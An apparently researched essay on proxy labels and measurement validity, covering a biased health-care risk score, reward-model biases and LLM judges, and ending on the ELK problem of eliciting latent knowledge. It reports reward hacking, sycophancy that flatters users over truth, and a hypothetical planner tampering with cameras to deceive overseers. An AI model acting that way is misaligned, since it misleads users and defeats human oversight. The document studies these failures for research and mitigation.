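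To show how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated a selection without it, replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase indicates the size of the gap, but a better score would not produce the same result. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not known when a score is calculated, and it never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one.

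### The kinds of validity, one by one

Jacobs and Wallach use this score to illustrate content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. The table also covers convergent validity and two other kinds from their framework. Scores have *face validity* if they look plausible, and *hypothesis validity* if they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept.

| Validity | Question for this score | Data that answer it | Answer |
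|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do high scores look plausible? | Illness among high scorers | Yes. Sicker people do cost more. |
| Content | Does cost reflect need and nothing else? | What determines a patient's costs | No. It also reflects access to care. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of need? | Chronic conditions, blood tests, blood pressure | Only partly. A given score goes with worse health in Black patients. |
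| Discriminant | Do scores avoid measuring something else? | Costs of equally ill patients | No. Black patients cost $1,801 less. |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later health equally well for both groups? | Chronic conditions in the next year | No. The averages were 4.8 and 3.8. |
| Hypothesis | Do scores show that the sicker group needs more care? | Average scores and illness | Barely. Black patients averaged 1.9 conditions against 1.2, but the 52nd percentile against the 50th. |
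| Consequential | Are the effects acceptable? | Who gets a place | No. Healthier white patients go ahead of sicker Black patients. |

Several of these answers rest on the same count of chronic conditions, so the table does not contain seven independent pieces of evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach point to the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%, as a warning sign about the score's discriminant validity. But Black patients made up only 12% of the sample, so an auditor who compared only these two shares might have concluded that the score favoured them. To judge whether 18% is too low, an auditor also needs a measure of how ill the patients were.

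*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the auditor specifies use of care as the concept to be measured. If the concept is need, the label fails the check on content validity, before anyone looks at the data.

### A procedure for checking a label

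Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) later turned the study into *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators. They distinguish the "ideal target", which a score should predict, from the "actual target", which it does predict. They call the harm from a mismatch *label choice bias* and report that it was the most common cause of bias in the algorithms they had studied. No automatic check can find this bias, because someone has to state the ideal target first.

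Their method comes down to four steps:

1. Write down the concept, starting from the decision that the score informs. Here the decision is who gets extra care, so the concept is health needs that extra care could meet.
2. List other measures of the concept, such as diagnoses, blood tests and emergency visits.
3. Rank people by score and divide them into bins, such as percentiles. In each bin, calculate the average of each alternative measure separately for each group. If the groups differ, test the difference at the score where the decision changes.
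4. Retrain the model on labels closer to the concept and compare whom it selects.

The decision also determines which errors to compare. To decide who gets a rapid assessment, most US emergency departments use an index based partly on how many resources a patient will probably use. A rapid assessment costs little, so missing a critical case matters more than a false alarm. The researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, and found that the index detected these much better in white patients than in Black patients.

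The *Playbook* gives other examples of doubtful proxies. Clinics try to predict which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but they use data on all missed appointments, including those missed for lack of transport. Programs that predict a new disease learn from the codes on insurance bills, which depend on the doctor and the hospital's billing practices.

### Three labels for the same patients

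Obermeyer and colleagues carried out the fourth step on the hospital's data. They trained three new models on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

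| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, and the models differed most in the racial make-up of the groups they chose. The 26.7% figure is a more realistic guide than 46.5% to what changing the label could achieve. The researchers describe all three models as reasonably good at predicting all three outcomes, but the group chosen by the third model had 41% more of the chronic conditions than the first model's group. The cost label therefore also made the score worse at finding illness in general.

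None of these labels is best for every purpose. A programme that aims mainly to save money might choose avoidable cost. The procedure makes the choice of label explicit and shows what it would change.

Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrollment rate at each score level but chosen patients at random, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%.

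Comparing labels may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that compared the same three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that removing inputs can help when nobody has recorded a better label. Suppose a model predicts a proxy Ỹ from inputs *X* and *Z*, while the true outcome is Y\*. If the model is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out reduces its average squared error on Y\* whenever *Z*'s correlations with Ỹ and Y\* have opposite signs among people with the same *X*.

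Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the area to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

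They also trained two cost models on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, one with all 150 inputs and one without past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. This result shows that inputs also matter when the label is a poor proxy, although the *Playbook* advises auditors to focus on the label rather than the inputs. But to apply the rule, a developer has to know or assume how each input relates to the true outcome.

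### Every alternative is also a proxy

Chronic conditions are a proxy too. Patients are diagnosed only if they see a doctor, so people with poor access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and adds that even blood pressure readings exist only for patients who come in for care.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records miss, using data on 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of the people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of a diagnosis or treatment. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline result unrecorded.

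Because of the gaps in the records, models trained on recorded diagnoses were worse at choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. They found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses had the lowest AUC for detecting anaemia in the blood tests, so a developer who used later diagnoses to choose between models would have picked the wrong one.

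The direction of the bias also varies. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) used a US survey in which everyone had a blood test, and found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates the diabetes risk of racial minorities. But in the British data, non-white participants with unrecorded anaemia were 14 percentage points more likely than white ones to have it recorded within five years. An auditor can't assume that diagnoses understate illness in minority groups.

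The true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions if the hospital's Black patients had more undiagnosed illness. If doctors recorded Black patients' illnesses more readily, part of the recorded gap came from record-keeping.

Blood tests help here because record-keeping can't raise a patient's blood sugar. At the same score, Black patients' average level of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. But test results could overstate how sick Black patients were on average if they mostly had tests when they were already ill. Poor access to care would then make the gap too small in diagnoses and too large in test results. Both measures showed Black patients to be sicker, which is hard to explain by poor access alone, though the size of the gap remains uncertain.

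This reasoning applies Campbell and Fiske's principle that agreement between measures is stronger evidence when their methods differ. The reasoning fails if the measures share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS counts arrests as crimes, so it would probably agree with other scores that do the same, and the agreement would hide the shared fault.

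The best solution is to measure the concept directly in everyone, or at least in a sample chosen without regard to who sought care. Otherwise, researchers can try to model how the labels went wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) adjusted diabetes diagnoses for people's health insurance, and predicted true diabetes better than ordinary regression did. But the adjustment depended on how much insurance affects the chance of a diagnosis, which researchers can't determine from diagnosis data alone.

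### The manufacturer and the regulators

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 this was an experiment, and the researchers hoped it would lead to changes in a later version of the product.

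The *Playbook* proposes that regulators use its approach to write guidance and investigate algorithms already in use. It cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) as a legal precedent. In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for its staff. The prisons wanted strong guards, but they used size as a proxy for strength and so discriminated against women. In Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, Emily Bembeneck, who helped write the guide, called better regulation one of the best ways to address algorithmic bias. The US Federal Trade Commission hosts a copy of the *Playbook* online, but this does not mean it has adopted the method.

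### Validity protocols for machine learning

Researchers have since proposed similar procedures for machine learning in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies validity theory to benchmarks, the shared tests that researchers use to rank models. In its procedure, a researcher states the conclusion they want to draw from a score, lists the conditions that conclusion depends on, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

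They break such conclusions down into five kinds of inference:

| Inference | What the researcher concludes from a good score |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will do as well on new data of the same kind. |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other benchmarks for the task. |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at the task itself. |
| Predictability | No model could do much better. |
| Decision | People should use it for a particular purpose. |

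The care score supports a generalisation inference about costs, but the decision to use it depended on conceptualisation, the step from costs to need. The argument fails at that step because predicting costs is a different task from predicting need.

Freiesleben and Zezulka test their approach on ImageNet. When other researchers collected new images in the same way, models scored about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same ranking. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures also have more than one plausible label. The benchmark therefore supports conclusions about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other data. Limiting conclusions to rankings would not have fixed the care score, because hospitals used it to rank patients and the ranking was wrong.

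*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is written for researchers who measure concepts such as creativity or bias by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts. Under its Construct Validity Protocol, researchers first define the concept and the features that could be mistaken for it, then design the measure to reduce those features' influence, and finally report the evidence on "Validity Cards". The cards cover reliability, agreement with an independent measure, separation from unintended features, differences between known groups, and prediction of outside outcomes.

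They also reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven gave rigorous evidence for reliability, one for convergent validity and none for discriminant validity. These counts depend on strict definitions, and the researchers recommend that future reviews use independent coders.

To demonstrate two of the cards, Li, Yu and colleagues built a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. To test discriminant validity, they measured how well other features predicted the score. Length and style explained 2% of its variation, while topic explained 78%. Adding the score to these features raised the AUC for predicting human labels of gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983.

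It is hard to tell whether the 78% is a serious failure. The topic measure came from the words in each comment, and the highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!" If the topic measure picked up "thanks", it was partly measuring gratitude itself. But the score was also high for a sarcastic comment that thanked someone and then called them ungrateful, so it may have relied too much on the word. The protocol suggests a more direct test, rewriting each text to remove the concept but keep the topic and then comparing the scores. The gratitude example did not include this test.

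## Reward models trained on human preferences

Chatbot developers can't directly measure how good an answer is, so they use people's choices as a proxy. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train a *reward model* to predict many thousands of these choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-N* selection.

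Unintended features do more harm when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. A toxicity classifier that reacts to dialect misclassifies comments but does not change them. If a reward model scores answers higher for containing bullet points, training makes the chatbot write more of them. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the score rises without the answers improving.

### Turning choices into scores

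Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have the scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The log-odds equal the difference between the scores, as in the Rasch model, but the formula has no term for the labeller, so it treats all labellers as alike. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training objective, which adds up this loss over all pairs:

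loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

A reward model is a classifier of pairs of answers, and its label records which answer a labeller chose, which may not be the better one. Suppose two answers contain the same information, but one uses bullet points and 73% of labellers choose it. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores that answer one point higher. If 73% of labellers choose a correct answer over an incorrect one, the correct answer also gains one point, so a chatbot trained on these scores can gain as much from using bullet points as from being right.

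Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't solve this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules can explain the same choices, however large the dataset. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, the labels don't show which property the labellers wanted.

### Length, formatting and agreement

Length is the best-known unintended feature. Labellers often choose the longer answer, and a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Headings, lists and bold type can have a similar effect. Another worry is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter the user. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training on human approval might produce it, and Perez and others demonstrated it in language models the next year.

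Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in the preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the workers' choices from these comparisons. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

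No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness, like matching the user's beliefs, made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the reward model's scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one. It scored the sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. Part of this difference was probably a reward for detail and polish, because the plain corrections gave no details, while the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a similar reward model. When the truthful answer also explained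 the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer was still preferred 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

When Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this reward model, some but not all kinds of sycophancy increased. The chatbot was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

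*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) suggests that labellers reward flattery less than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues argue that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, on a scale from 0 to 6. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

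| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena (users of a website for comparing chatbots) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (labellers in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small, and many come from cases where the user was right. But LMArena's users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly disfavoured it. Reward models trained on the two datasets could therefore score flattery quite differently.

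### Features that nobody chose in advance

GPT-4 could compare answers only on the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues had listed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-step method for finding features without a list written in advance.

**Finding the differences.** The method converts both answers to embeddings and subtracts one from the other. The result, *e*, is a list of numbers that describes how the answers differ, but no single number in it has a readable meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* translates it into a short list of features. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder W and a decoder V:

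z = the largest entries of We, with all others set to zero

ê = Vz

Training adjusts W and V to bring the reconstruction ê as close as possible to e. Here z has 32 entries, of which an average of four per pair may be nonzero. For 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 largest of the 3,200 entries. Because the network rebuilds each difference from so few entries, each entry tends to capture one contrast that recurs in many pairs, such as a list versus a paragraph.

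To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then checks the description by reading 300 other pairs and deciding which answer fits it better, without seeing the feature's values. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these decisions and the values the *fidelity* of the name. They keep a name if the correlation is statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested. This threshold is low, because with 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The researchers treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading examples.

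**Relating them to choices.** A regression then estimates how each feature affects the labellers' choices:

log-odds that A is chosen = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length

The length term matters because formatted answers are often longer. Without it, β would mix the effect of formatting with the effect of length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. A small number of readable features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some labellers for Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

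| Choices from | What the answer does | Change in its chance of being chosen, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
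| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Developers often mix preference datasets, although LMArena's users vote against refusals and HH-RLHF's workers prefer a refusal when the request is unethical. The refusals that LMArena's users rejected were often correct, and the answers they chose instead were often unsafe.

The sustainability result is an example of a spurious correlation. Three quarters of the labellers for Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

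### Evidence about the data and evidence about the model

These effects show what labellers chose but do not establish why, because the regression holds only length constant. The two answers in an LMArena pair usually come from different chatbots, so if better chatbots use more Markdown, some of the 19 points may be due to better content. The effects also do not establish what any particular reward model learned, since several scoring rules can fit the same choices.

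To test one link between the labels and a model, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's choices and measured how often it ranked safe answers first. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The score rose to 46.2%, and performance on other tasks did not fall significantly. Only the labels had changed, so the original labels must have caused much of the failure.

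The method also shows where labellers differ. Labellers for Community Alignment disagreed most about whether to prefer lists or paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Like the models of individual labellers in hate-speech research, a reward model can give each person a separate weight for such a feature. Learning each person's weight for this one feature from 16 conversations improved the AUC by about 1%.

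### Reward models that follow a mistaken user

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models rely on the user's opinion. Four were near the top of a public ranking and one was older. They first kept only the questions on which a model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a suggestion from the user to each question and scored the same answers again. The two versions of each question form a counterfactual pair. Because the model had already ranked the correct answer first, a change in how it ranks the answers can't be attributed to an inability to identify the correct one.

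| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The DeBERTa figures may not show sycophancy. Even when the user's suggestion was correct, this model switched away from its own correct answer 40% of the time, so any added text seems to disrupt its output. The AllenAI-Llama-8B figures fit sycophancy much better, since that model almost always followed correct suggestions and followed incorrect ones more than half the time.

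The same five models also relied on other features. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five scored the confident version higher. To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either of similar length or padded to about 480 words. The older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected training data to remove the reward for length, penalised padding so much that they more often ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

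Some of these biases are easy to reduce without retraining. The researchers averaged a model's activations for padded answers and for short ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, **p**, of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations, **h**, of every new answer:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and in some models the bias for an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 points. It didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the "agreement" direction made the models follow fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. The same direction probably carries useful information about whether an answer fits the question.

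### Explanations tested by rewriting

Fein and colleagues knew which biases to test, whereas He and colleagues trained a language model, the explainer, to propose them. The explainer reads two answers and their scores and suggests which feature the reward model rewarded, such as a more formal style. Another language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then trained the explainer on a new set of preferences built from the explanations that passed and those that failed.

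On 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Even after training, more than half of these plausible explanations failed at least one test, which is a good reason to check a language model's account of a reward model before accepting it.

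The explainer and a filtering step used 50 pairs to identify six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. These included biases towards padding, repeating the user's details, and a polished style, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". To correct the biases, He and colleagues added these features to answers that labellers had rejected and trained the reward model to keep ranking the other answer higher. Its score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training.

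Rewrites can change more than the intended feature, as they did with UNMASK's sentence pairs. He et al. mention a method by Reber et al. that corrects for this by rewriting twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. The method compares the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting are likely to appear in both.

### When one bias replaces another

The newer models' dislike of long answers suggests that correcting a reward model can create new faults. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated a different kind, which they call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, on a reward model's scores and subtracted a penalty for every word fragment, or token, that it wrote. With the largest penalty, the results changed as follows:

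| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right answers from wrong by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure shifting from length to confidence, because hedges lengthen answers and reward models already penalise them. The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence reduced accuracy, since shorter answers may have caused both.

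The researchers also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a substitution. Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features are normally distributed. In that case, if the weight on length changes, then

change in average confidence = (covariance of length and confidence) × (change in the weight on length) / β

The covariance is measured in the answers the chatbot would write before training on the reward, and β is the strength of a term that keeps the trained chatbot close to that starting point. Suppose β is 1 and a developer lowers the weight on length from 1 to 0. If the chatbot's longer answers contain more hedges, so that the covariance of length and confidence is −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. The two cases differ only in the chatbot, and the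 reward model, the correction and every test-set score are identical. The developer therefore could not predict the change in confidence from the test set, even knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

The remedy is to compare the chatbot's answers, or those that best-of-N selects, with and without the correction. A developer has to measure the quality of the answers and the features that nobody tried to correct, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none whose developers reported all of these measurements. For twelve, the developers showed that answers improved after training or selection, but they didn't track the other features.

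They also retested one published correction for length. Across all answers in a test set, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across all answers was the wrong measure.

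### Would a judge notice a worse answer?

Many developers now have a general language model judge answers, guided by written instructions, instead of training a separate reward model. Tests of these judges mostly check whether a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers, and a judge that always returned the same verdict would pass any test of this kind.

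In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore proposed a test with two conditions. For a judge J, an answer x and an edited version x′,

J(x′) = J(x) if the edit preserves the quality being judged

J(x′) ≠ J(x) if the edit changes it

They call the share of edits that meet the first condition *invariance* and the share that meet the second *sensitivity*. Both have to be reported together, because the judge with the constant verdict has an invariance of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that changed its verdict after any edit would have an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

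The researchers applied the test to one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim, as in changing "may improve" to "improves". A language model wrote the edits, but three people independently decided whether each one made the claim broader or stronger. Otherwise, the experiment would have tested language models against another language model's opinion. Seven judges then graded the sentences, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off between verdicts so that its invariance was at least 0.90.

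| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes (scope) | 44.5% |
| Extension to another field | Yes (scope) | 44.5% |
| Deleted condition | Yes (strength) | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Yes (scope) | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes (scope) | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes (strength) | 23.5% |
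| Deleted hedge | Yes (strength) | 21.0% |
| Different word order | No | 8.4% |
| Different tone | No | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |

The seven judges had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven detected wider scope more often than greater strength. If such a judge labelled the training data for a reward model, a chatbot could drop its hedges with little risk of a lower grade.

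These figures probably understate what judges can do. Most of the seven judges were the smaller, cheaper models in their families. A judge may also have lowered its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off, which is more likely when the cut-off is chosen for high invariance. The invariance figure doesn't cover changes in length. The researchers had written edits meant to pad a sentence without changing its meaning, but the three labellers couldn't agree that the meaning was unchanged. Early versions added phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim.

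Agreement with human choices is a poor substitute for this test. In a variant of the partial-input test, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only surface properties such as length, punctuation and formatting. The classifiers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark for judges. RewardBench was built so that the better answer would not be longer, and always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Accuracy was close to chance only on RM-Bench, at 54.7%, where each pair of answers appears in three styles.

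### When the labeller is a model

When a language model supplies the labels, its habits can enter the reward model as a person's can, even if its written instructions forbid them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Constitutions to Control*, using Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each graded a set of answers on these criteria and separately ranked the answers according to the constitution. A regression then found the weights on the criteria that best reproduced each model's rankings.

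The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have had a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. A reward model trained on Gemma's rankings would therefore have rewarded sycophancy. The positive weight is a correlation, and Gemma also graded the sycophancy, so errors in those grades may have contributed. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. After they retrained the chatbot, its ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like the text, even for kinds of text that were absent from the training data.

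Instructions can also cause the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should favour answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small chatbot twice, once on grades from rules that promoted the value and once on grades from rules that promoted its opposite. For all 20, the chatbot trained with rules that promoted the value agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 2.95 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions.

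Gaebler and colleagues also put a known bias into labels that ranked job recommendations, by reversing a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes. As that share grew, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. Chatbots trained with the weighted criteria changed little. One criterion recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which of them it favoured, so the reward model had almost no way to represent the stereotype. Leaving out inputs helps here for the same reason that leaving out the neighbourhood helped the model that predicted arrests. It protects only against biases that the remaining criteria can't represent, so it did not prevent sycophancy, which had its own criterion.

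## Truth and lie probes in language models

Labellers can reward the truth only when they recognise it, so a reward model trained on their choices can favour agreement with the user instead. Some researchers therefore look for a representation of truth in the language model's activations. If the activations record whether a statement is true, a probe might detect a falsehood that no reader of the text would notice. But the probe is also a classifier, so it can learn a feature other than truth that fits its training data.

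### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planning program looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looked good whatever was happening. The prediction model might represent the tampering internally, but the predicted picture would not show it.

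To extract this information, developers could train a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions by reading the prediction model's internal state. Two very different reporters would do well in training, which would use questions that people had already answered. A *direct translator* reports what the prediction model represents as happening. A *human simulator*, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, uses only the observations and infers the rest as a person would. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with a camera that watches a diamond. The table adds an ordinary theft to that example.

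| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the third case, where a person who saw the picture would answer "yes". The human simulator scores higher if developers include that label, and the two reporters tie if developers leave out such cases. The human simulator is the extreme case of a label-dependent concept, so more labels of the same kind don't help.

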